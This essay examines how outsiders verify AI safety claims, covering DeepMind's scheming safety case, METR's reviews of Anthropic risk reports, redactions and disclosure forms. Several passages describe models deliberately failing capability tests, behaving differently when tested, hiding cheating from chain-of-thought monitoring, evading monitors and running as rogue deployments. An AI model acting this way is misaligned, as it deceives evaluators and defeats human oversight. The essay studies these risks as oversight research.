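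A safety case mainly supplies one of the four conditions for checking a claim, the stated link between the evidence and the conclusion. It can also make the content easier to refute, as the time limits do here. But an outsider would still need the monitoring logs and the test record, which the developer could keep private. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) proposes that companies commit to writing safety cases at set milestones, partly in response to complaints that outsiders can't verify the companies' safety policies.

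### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most capable humans and basic "situational awareness", roughly an understanding of what it is and how people are using it. It claimed that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities, citing five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness.

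A critic can see from this structure what would refute the conclusion. They would have to show either that Gemini had both situational awareness and stealth, or that a model could cause severe harm without having both. Proving situational awareness alone wouldn't be enough, because DeepMind could still rely on Gemini's lack of stealth.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six reviewed the case using Assurance 2.0. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on it for three months. They used DeepMind's paper, its safety framework and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers had much less contact with the developer than METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. DeepMind clarified what the top claim meant before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft.

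The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. Two then checked the logic, taking one branch each before criticising each other's work. Others looked for ways the model could cause harm that DeepMind had missed, and the team assessed whether the cited literature and tests supported the claims. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that DeepMind hadn't justified its conclusion.

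Many of the problems were apparent on first reading, and the reviewers with more experience in AI and safety engineering spotted more of them. This suggests that writing out the argument saves a critic a lot of work. The review doesn't show how much Assurance 2.0 added, since the team had studied the method the week before. Bloomfield also helped invent the method, so the review isn't an independent test of its value.

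The final list has 20 defeaters, and DeepMind had already acknowledged ten of them. For example, it noted that its human comparison scores were few and noisy, and that AI agents might act too quickly for people to supervise. The reviewers praised this unusual candor. But DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold in the near future without estimating how much these doubts mattered or explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable.

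### Which gaps would more detail have closed?

The table gives the main gaps and what DeepMind would have had to do about each.

| Gap | What would close it |
|---|---|
| It was unclear whether DeepMind used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research | One sentence |
| DeepMind didn't define "severe harm" | A definition, preferably with numbers |
| "Internal deployment" could mean DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees | A description of the users, tools and supervision |
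| The top claim covered any severe harm from a misaligned model, but the argument covered only scheming | A narrower claim, or more argument |
| DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" about human oversight but didn't provide them | Publishing them, if they exist and are convincing |
| Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness measured almost the same ability | New tests |
| A capable model might fail a test deliberately | Better ways of testing |

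DeepMind could have closed the first four gaps by writing more carefully, which would have helped critics a good deal. For example, DeepMind didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers had to use their own definition (losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident). DeepMind could also dismiss almost any counterexample by saying that the harm wasn't severe enough.

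The reviewers did offer counterexamples to one important sub-claim, that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind used this claim to argue that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

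Knight Capital's loss is too small to count as severe under the reviewers' definition. CrowdStrike's is large enough, and it refutes the sub-claim as DeepMind worded it. DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate harm, not an accident. But the reviewers' point would still partly hold, because a misaligned model might deliberately make the kind of change that engineers have let through by mistake. DeepMind would then need evidence that its oversight catches such changes, which a better definition wouldn't provide.

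The gaps in the tests are harder to fix. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that evidence is strong only if it would be much less likely were the claim false. One measure they recommend is

(P(E|C) − P(E|not C)) / (P(E|C) + P(E|not C)),

where P(E|C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E|not C) is its probability if the claim is false. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence and close to 0 for weak evidence.

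Suppose a model without a dangerous ability fails a test 95% of the time, while a model with the ability fails it 5% of the time. A failed test then scores 0.90 as evidence that the model lacks the ability. If a model with the ability would deliberately fail 80% of the time, the score drops to about 0.09. Publishing every prompt and transcript might not help, because a model that fails deliberately could produce transcripts very similar to those of a model that lacks the ability.

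The reviewers didn't assign probabilities to DeepMind's evidence because they thought these would be too subjective. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked the abilities measured, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. DeepMind had mostly tested the model by itself, whereas employees might use it with memory, other software and information about the company. The reviewers found weighing the evidence valuable but the results "not directly useful".

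The reviewers also doubted that behavioural tests could ever be enough on their own. They write that in industries where failures can be catastrophic, engineers typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. To be 95% confident of that, a developer would need about three billion independent tests without a failure. No AI developer could meet this standard by testing. The reviewers applied it without knowing whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make a real decision. If the case was only a research paper, some of their criticisms are too harsh.

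### What process do the reviewers recommend?

The reviewers recommend that outsiders try to prove the system unsafe, because the developer has probably spent most of its effort trying to prove it safe. Each reviewer should judge what the main dangers and the weakest parts of the case are before seeing what the developer or the other reviewers think.

The reviewers also want reviews to have several rounds. With closer contact, they could have rejected DeepMind's case early and asked for the missing information. Instead, they spent time working out what system DeepMind was describing and how it might cause harm.

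Developers would supply the argument in a structured form so that reviewers don't have to piece it together from a model card. They would state which decision the case supports, which version of the model it covers, and what evidence would overturn the conclusion (a falsification condition). They would also provide prompts, thresholds and sample logs, and preferably let trusted reviewers run tests. If a developer had to keep some material confidential, it would say that the material exists and explain its role in the argument.

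In one recommendation, the reviewers ask DeepMind to argue that the model lacks both stealth and situational awareness, rather than at least one of them. The case would then be easier to refute, because a critic would only need to show that the model had either ability. It would also be more reassuring if it survived.

### How confident should anyone be in the top claim?

Assurance 2.0 assesses confidence in three stages. The developer first builds the positive argument and checks that the reasoning is valid and the evidence strong. The developer then searches for defeaters and tries to answer them, and finally records any remaining doubts and decides whether the risk they leave is acceptable. An unanswered defeater makes the claim it challenges, and every claim above it, "unsupported". It makes sense to estimate a probability that the top claim is true only after the case has passed these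 checks.

The simplest way to estimate confidence in a safety case's top claim is to multiply the probabilities of its parts. Suppose the maker of Model M writes a safety case with seven parts, all of which must be true, and is 95% confident in each. If the parts are independent, its confidence in the top claim is only 0.95⁷, or about 70%.

| Parts, each with 95% confidence | Confidence if the parts are independent | Lowest possible confidence |
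|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 86% | 85% |
| 7 | 70% | 65% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% |

Independence means that learning one part is false wouldn't change the probability that another is false. Assuming independence is often unrealistic. In the cyberattack example, the same team and budget might support the monitoring and the emergency procedure, so they could fail together. If the seven parts of Model M's case were always true or false together, confidence in the top claim would be 95%.

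The last column avoids the assumption by adding up the doubts. Seven doubts of 5% make 35%, so the confidence can't be below 65%, however the parts are related. (Barrett and colleagues say that this lower bound also requires independence, but it doesn't.)

Barrett and colleagues calculated that each of the seven parts of their small cyberattack example would need about 99.3% confidence to give 95% overall. When they instead assigned 60%, 90% and 80% to the evidence behind the three sub-claims and included the side claims, overall confidence was only about 20%. A complete safety case would have many more parts.

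Under this method, adding an uncertain side claim lowers the calculated confidence, even if the developer has only written down something it was already assuming. A developer that left the assumption out would get a higher number for a worse document. Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual adjustments for this, but these are subjective. Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby also caution that the numbers are mainly useful for comparing arguments or finding weak points. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had negative views of putting numbers on confidence, and only one had a positive view.

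*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes the simpler alternative of reporting how many identified defeaters the developer has resolved. A count such as "18 out of 20" is easy to check against the list, but it treats all defeaters as equally important, so a developer could improve its score by adding trivial doubts and answering them.

### The Nimrod and the case against safety cases

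The best-known warning about safety cases is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed the danger.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had produced the safety case between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave, quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, says it cost more than £400,000 and calls it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. According to the summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open"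 and another 30% "Unclassified".

An open hazard is much like an unanswered defeater, so under the rules of Assurance 2.0 the claim that the aircraft was safe would have counted as unsupported. But this rule works only if someone with the power to act on the list of hazards reads it. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave said the customer signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base, who knew the aircraft best, had no part in writing it, and very few of them knew it existed.

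Haddon-Cave thought that length had made military safety cases worse. Their writers gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and some added pages to justify their invoices. Some diagrams were yards long and gave readers "a false comfort in complexity". Haddon-Cave also quoted Lord Cullen, who investigated a fatal rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. Cullen thought a safety case needn't contain the details of every risk assessment, as long as it explained the methods and where to find the details. This would make a case easier to read, but outsiders could check it only if they had access to those details.

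Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes the more general criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A team that has to show a system is safe will tend to look for reasons to think so. According to Andrew Rae's summary of Leveson's view in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, the regulator may then adopt the same outlook.

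If Leveson is right, extra detail could make the problem worse, because the developer would choose most of that detail to support its own conclusion. The Nimrod safety case fits this argument. Haddon-Cave said military safety cases tended to be "self-fulfilling prophesies", in which engineers argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe.

Defenders reply that confirmation bias isn't unique to safety cases. Peter Ladkin asked on the mailing list why the people who approve civil aircraft don't suffer from it "in spades". In the same discussion, an engineer who had used a safety case on a three-year rail project agreed that bias was a problem but thought it affected every kind of regulation. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to replace safety cases with another system, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to judge a biased safety case.

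Bloomfield and Rushby's answer is more useful because they propose ways to reduce the bias. The developer has to record doubts as part of the case, and a separate team could write a countercase arguing that the system is unsafe. External reviewers can also reduce the bias. Barrett and colleagues cite a review of a missile defence system in which outsiders discovered a risk of accidental launch, partly because they weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

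Haddon-Cave didn't want to abolish safety cases either, and called them "invaluable" when used properly. The review recommended shorter "Risk Cases", written with the help of the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The new name was meant to remind everyone that the job was to manage risks rather than assume safety.

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern, but they reject some other criticisms, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project. All three work on safety cases at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the method, yet they call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. Most of it is interviews and accounts of successful projects, without a comparison group. They think the useful question is whether and when safety cases work better than the alternatives,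 and they found almost no research that could answer it.

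## What do reviewers learn from detail that the public never sees?

A reviewer who sees a company's confidential evidence can find mistakes in its safety documents that nobody could find from the published text. METR, which tested Mythos 5.1 before release, has found several such mistakes in a year of reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. It has also agreed with Anthropic each time that the risk was low, sometimes because of evidence it couldn't publish. Where METR relied on that evidence, the public has to trust METR as well as Anthropic.

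### An answer that changed when METR asked again

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report in October 2025 together with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

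The outsiders who reviewed DeepMind's safety case had only public documents. METR had the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's teams, and samples of data from the company's alignment tests. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions behind its judgement and asked whether the company could confirm each one. For example, METR wanted to assume that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests, and that Anthropic hadn't penalised the model in training for writing down thoughts about deception or cheating.

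The assumption about penalties matters because Anthropic relied partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training penalizes a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. Its chain of thought would then look innocent whether or not it was cheating. Anthropic first replied that training had included a negligible amount of this penalty. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

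The checklist was useful because it made Anthropic state its background assumptions explicitly, so they could be shown to be wrong. A longer report might not have exposed the error, since Anthropic seems not to have known about it until METR asked.

METR published the questions but not the answers. To test the answers, it asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them, and Anthropic let it contact volunteers privately. This is a good way to catch a company misleading its reviewer, but METR had done only one interview when it published. That employee's beliefs were broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers.

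METR thought the redactions in the public report were reasonable because they covered technical details that could help competitors. Only two of the redacted subjects mattered to its assessment: how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR used redacted information when it agreed that Anthropic's conclusion also applied to Opus 4.1. The public had to rely on METR about the computing estimates, which METR took from Anthropic and couldn't directly verify.

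### Objections settled in private

Anthropic's next report of this kind covered Claude Opus 4.6, and METR again agreed, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic had cut five passages from the public version. METR read all five and thought that publishing them would disadvantage Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. Anthropic could, however, have released some of the information in one passage with little disadvantage. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

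The private correspondence probably mattered more. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and because of the answers it dropped three objections and softened others. One of the softened objections concerned a scan that Anthropic had run on its training environments to see whether any rewarded a model for seeking power. METR learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments, and that people had looked at those and found them no more worrying than the rest. It reduced the objection from significant to minor.

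In another case, Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. METR became slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had unnoticed faults.

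Readers can see one of METR's disagreements with Anthropic but can't judge who is right. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 in training and abilities that it was very unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR replied that the changes were too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to be strong evidence about Opus 4.6. METR based this partly on its own uncertain test results and partly on what Anthropic had told it privately about the changes. The only redaction to METR's review reworded one minor point to reveal less about those changes.

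Even with access to the unredacted report, METR had two main objections: the model might recognise tests and behave differently in them, and Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. METR complained of a "relative lack of falsifiable predictions" about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete, and reviewers can't find such predictions in an unredacted report if the company never wrote them.

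Anthropic revised the report after seeing a draft of METR's review, and METR then withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the withdrawn issues was a request for Anthropic to say more clearly, and if possible in testable terms, what abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR published separate reviews of the original and revised reports, and its summary of both recommends the review of the original (METR, 2026). If METR had published only the review of the revised report, readers wouldn't have known how much of the final argument was there before METR criticized it.

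### The respondent who didn't answer

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of its tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it, and reported that none of them believed it could.

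Readers of the system card already knew that five of the 16 people surveyed had first given a more worrying answer, and that Anthropic had then contacted them. Anthropic also gave METR the survey questions and summaries of those follow-up conversations for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR found that one of the five had never directly said that the threshold hadn't been met. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted them with the others. The accurate count was 15 people who thought the model probably didn't meet the threshold and one who hadn't directly answered.

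This is the clearest case in these reviews of confidential detail showing that a published statement was false. The error is small, though, and the survey's wording was a bigger problem. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. Anthropic's result was therefore compatible with a fairly high average estimate of the danger. Employees could also see from the title that the survey concerned a danger threshold, and the key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have encouraged reassuring answers.

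Publishing the survey questions seems unlikely to help an attacker or a competitor. If Anthropic had put them in an appendix, any reader could have criticised the 50% option, and reviewers would have needed confidential access only to find the miscounted respondent.

METR found the evidence in the report inadequate. From that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. Private information about how staff used the model, and examples of the model's mistakes, made METR more confident but weren't enough. METR eventually agreed because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating an important field of research.

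So the judgement depended partly on public evidence. But nobody can look for public reports about a model that a company uses only internally. As companies keep more of their strongest models to themselves, reviewers will have to depend more on what the companies show them.

### Examples that pointed the other way

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), all of METR, were much more critical in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based their October review only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic had said. But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"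 and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026) led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring of its own use of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version is detailed. Its argument about misalignment has eight numbered claims, two of them divided into sub-claims, followed by a discussion of limitations. An appendix describes this monitoring and how Anthropic evaluated its automated monitors. A reader could easily take this detail as evidence that the monitoring works well.

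METR had found most earlier redactions unimportant to its conclusions, and had used some redacted information to support Anthropic's case. These examples instead weakened that case. Readers can't tell from a redaction mark whether the missing passage supports or weakens a company's case, so without a reviewer they might reasonably have assumed that the cuts didn't matter.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, because describing what a monitor missed could show someone how to get past it. But the public still doesn't know how much weaker the monitoring is. Missing 5% of serious incidents and missing half of them would both be worse than a reader might have assumed, but they call for very different responses.

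### More access, more redactions

On 15 October 2026, five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced that METR would get much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this access as "employee-like" and explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and publish their evidence and conclusions. According to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026), the arrangement covers six METR staff, who also got company hardware and a place to work.

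METR published two documents on this basis in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought the models might have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

The other document covers how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and suggested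 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence looks like the more specific of the two because it rules out every value of two or above. But Anthropic thought such values were plausible, so the sentence rules out more than the company's evidence justified. Readers weren't told about this uncertainty, which Anthropic could have expressed in half a sentence without revealing how it trains its models.

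According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

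Deeper access will often lead to more redactions, because the most informative evidence about a company's research is also what its competitors most want. The five passages missing from the Opus 4.6 report hardly affected METR's view. In November, a reader could learn what METR believed but not most of the reasons. Brinsa notes that even with deeper access, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models.

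### Who controls the text of a review?

Anthropic has had some power over the text of every METR review, and METR has disclosed what that power was.

| METR's review | Anthropic's power over the text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Review before publication, to protect confidential information | Nothing |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Redaction, and a veto on publication | One minor point reworded |
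| Automated research, May 2026 | Redaction, and a veto on publication | No redactions |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Redaction, and a veto on publication | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative removed |

A company with a veto could quietly stop critical reviews, which would make the published ones look better than the full set. Anthropic reduced this problem in the two reviews from spring 2026 by letting METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people would have noticed if one had never appeared. According to Akinai, Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis under the new arrangement.

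For the November documents, METR also had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers can use that information to tell which conclusions they can examine and which they have to take on trust, which they couldn't do if they were told only that a document "contains redactions".

METR has made a similar statement about four companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment, run from 16 February to 16 March, of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The assessment covered the risk of a "rogue deployment", roughly a group of agents running inside a company without its permission or control. The report states that, except where it says otherwise, none of the companies had redacted additional information that was important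 to METR's conclusions.

That statement is specific enough to be false, and an employee who knew of an important redaction could contradict it. The public can't test it, but it is still more useful than no statement, because METR would damage its reputation if it turned out to be wrong. A reviewer who works with four companies can also see whether one company's monitoring or security is unusually weak, which none of the companies can see alone.

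### Should the evidence stay private?

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and others argue that publishing more isn't enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to have deep, secure access to a company's private information, check its claims and compare its practices with agreed standards. Brundage also led the 2020 paper that asked developers to make verifiable claims, and this proposal partly answers who would verify them.

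Four proposed "AI Assurance Levels" would tell readers how much they can rely on an audit. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they verify continuously, with methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Such a scale would help readers of METR's reviews, because "METR agreed" can follow very different amounts of checking. In the pilot, METR took the computing estimates largely on trust and interviewed one employee. In October, it worked from a single document. Neither review comes close to the highest level, and METR doesn't suggest that either does.

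In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks outside verification is valuable but worries that the discussion is premature, because companies don't yet make structured, standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly verify or falsify. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra concludes that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

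A financial auditor can check a company's revenue in private because accountants agreed long ago on what counts as revenue, and other accountants could repeat the work. But two experts who read the same evidence about an AI model's hidden aims might disagree about what it means. If only one of them can read it, they can't have the debate that might lead to a shared standard.

METR's reviews support both positions. One auditor with the right document was enough to find the miscounted survey response, and confidential access works well for checking plain factual errors like that. The November assessment is closer to what worries Cotra. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. Other researchers' opinions would have been most useful there, but they couldn't give any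 because they hadn't seen the evidence.

Cotra's argument seems right about evidence that takes judgement to interpret, at least where publishing it would do little harm. It's less convincing for details of how companies train their models, because publishing those could speed up the competition that many people in the field want to slow down. But companies don't have to treat all private evidence alike. Anthropic could publish its survey questions now, and its older training details once competitors have adopted newer methods.

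### When nobody outside can look

Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed a rule for conference papers that at least a confidential panel must have seen any evidence researchers use to argue that a model is safe to release. METR has played roughly that panel's role for Anthropic.

If this rule applied to releases, the review would have to come first. Opus 4.6 was already in public use when METR reviewed the reports about it, so METR's agreement can't have been part of the case for releasing it. Waiting for the review could have delayed the release considerably. METR took about ten weeks from receiving the draft of the pilot report to publishing its review. The Opus 4.6 review took about three weeks to reach Anthropic's final check, and the one on automated research took more than seven. Companies that release a new model every few months would be reluctant to wait that long, although reviewers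 could start earlier if they had permanent access like METR's.

The computing estimates for Opus 4 are a harder case for the rule. METR saw the numbers, so they weren't hidden from outsiders, but it had no independent way to check them. If a company could satisfy the rule by showing a reviewer a figure without its basis, the reviewer's approval would add little. A stricter version would require that the reviewer could have discovered if the claim was false, the same test that applies to any other outsider.

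### What a reviewer has to disclose

A reviewer's report is also meant to convince readers of a conclusion about safety. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang and colleagues propose that evaluators report six kinds of information with their results: who the auditors are, what they covered, their methods, what they had access to, how they protected the integrity of the process, and how anyone can review or challenge the work. Most of the existing evaluation reports they examined left out important context, such as conflicts of interest and the type of access the evaluators had.

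METR does well on several of these. In most of its reviews of Anthropic, it lists the private material it saw, dates each stage and says what power Anthropic had over the text. In the three reviews up to May 2026, it also rated its agreement with each major claim separately from the quality of the evidence. The separate ratings were useful in the automated research review, where a single overall verdict would have hidden either METR's agreement with the conclusion or the significant faults it found in the reasoning.

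Independence is harder to show. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the companies they evaluate, which addresses the most obvious conflict of interest. But evaluators also depend on the company for access, and may worry about losing it if they write a harsh review. METR's October review called Anthropic's report far from adequate in the same week that Anthropic announced deeper access, which is some evidence that this worry hadn't silenced METR. However, Jurkovic and colleagues had started work before the announcement, so the review is only weak evidence of how reviewers will behave once they have more access to lose.

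A second team with the same access as the first could check the verdict, but readers couldn't, even with a complete audit card. METR listed the evidence it couldn't discuss in a table, which the second team could use to decide what to request.

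## Do more demanding forms bring more specific answers?

Many proposals for better AI documents, including audit cards, give writers a list of what to report. Stricter forms seem to produce more specific answers, but those answers are often still incomplete. Companies tend to leave gaps where an honest answer could help a competitor or someone who wants to sue them. No published study seems to have measured whether SB 53 or the EU Code changed what developers write in their cards.

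### What vendors wrote on 39 FactSheets

Before buying an AI system, many US state and local governments ask the vendor to fill in an AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions. The form comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies. (This is not the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research centre also known as GovAI.) For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues analysed 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from governments.

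The products included chatbots for residents and tools for reviewing building permits. Two researchers scored the answers separately on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, and then settled their disagreements. Sixteen of the 39 FactSheets got the top score for explaining the product's purpose and limits. Only seven got the top score on training data, while ten got the middle score and 22 got the lowest.

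On performance, none got the top score, and 21 gave no results, even though the form includes the question "What is your current level of performance on these metrics?"

Even a good score didn't mean a buyer could check the answer. One vendor reported 79.5% precision for its office chatbot, against a target of 90%. That figure is specific, but the vendor didn't describe the test, so a city that measured 65% couldn't show that the vendor was wrong. The maker of an AI writing tool got the top score on training data for explaining that it trains on a random sample of text from free personal accounts, with identifying details removed. A city official would find this useful but couldn't confirm it.

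Vendors type each answer into an open text box, which lets them decide what the question means. The performance question has three parts: which measures the vendor uses, how well the product does on them, and how a user can monitor it. Of the 21 vendors that gave no results, 18 mentioned a measure without a number. Their forms still looked complete because the box had text in it, and the Coalition mainly reviews FactSheets for completeness. A separate field for the score would have been visibly blank. Other vendors interpreted performance as business value, and one reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which doesn't measure how often the reports are wrong.

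Kuehnert and colleagues didn't compare open boxes with any other design, so the study can't show how much of the vagueness the boxes caused. In the interviews, vendors gave other reasons for holding back. The Coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, and some vendors treated theirs as an advertisement. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" that saw it. Vendors also worried that competitors would read their answers in the registry or through public-records requests, and one called the company's methods "our edge".

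Some vendors couldn't have answered even if they had wanted to. Many build their products on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and don't know what data that company used. Several people suggested adding a menu of common base models to the form. A city would then at least know whose data to ask about.

A better form could fix the ambiguous questions and perhaps the problem of base models, but vendors would still be afraid of their competitors. Some buyers had little interest in technical detail, and one official wanted to know only how the product solved the problem. Vendors and buyers both acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed answers.

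Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation than as an evaluation. One official described a vendor that gave fuller answers because it "felt safe in the relationship" and knew the questions weren't a trap. The paper advises the Coalition not to base its quality certification on the form alone. That advice is sensible for a city that can ask follow-up questions or run a trial, but members of the public have only what is on the form.

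These vendors were probably more open than most, because they had chosen to take part in the Coalition. Eight of the nine vendor interviewees worked at organisations with 50 people or fewer, so the study is only indirect evidence about larger companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Structured and loose research plans

Psychologists have run a closer test of form design. In preregistration, researchers write down their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data, so they can't later pick the analysis that gives the result they want. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, compared 52 plans written on a structured form with 53 written on a loose one. The structured form had 26 questions with detailed instructions, while the loose one gave very little guidance.

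Two coders scored each plan on 29 choices that a researcher could exploit, such as what to do with outliers (unusually high or low values). For each choice, a plan got 0 if it left the choice open, 1 if it settled it partly, 2 if it settled it fully, and 3 if it also explicitly ruled out doing anything else. For example, "we will remove outliers" would get 1, and adding an exact definition of an outlier would raise the score to 2. The scale measures specificity almost directly, because a higher score means that the plan leaves the researcher fewer options later.

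The median score was 0.81 for the structured form and 0.57 for the loose one. Bakker and colleagues summarised the difference with Cliff's delta, which compares every structured plan with every loose one:

δ = P(structured scores higher) − P(structured scores lower)

The researchers found a delta of 0.49, which they call large. If someone picked one plan of each kind at random, the structured one would score higher about three times in four. But both groups scored badly. The best structured plan averaged 1.47 out of 3, so even that plan left many choices at least partly open.

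The results for particular choices are more useful for anyone designing a form.

| Choice | Did the structured form ask about it? | Loose plans that left it open | Structured plans that left it open | Structured plans that settled it fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What result counts as a finding | Yes | 84.9% | 1.9% | 9.6% |
| How to treat missing data | Yes | 81.1% | 28.8% | 5.8% |
| Which statistical model to use | Yes | 37.7% | 1.9% | 32.7% |
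| What to do if the model's assumptions fail | No | 96.2% | 84.6% | 3.8% |
| Which software and estimation method to use | No | 96.2% | 90.4% | 3.8% |

Far fewer researchers ignored a subject when the structured form had a question about it, but most still answered only in part. The FactSheets also have partial answers, since most of the vendors who gave no performance results did name a performance measure.

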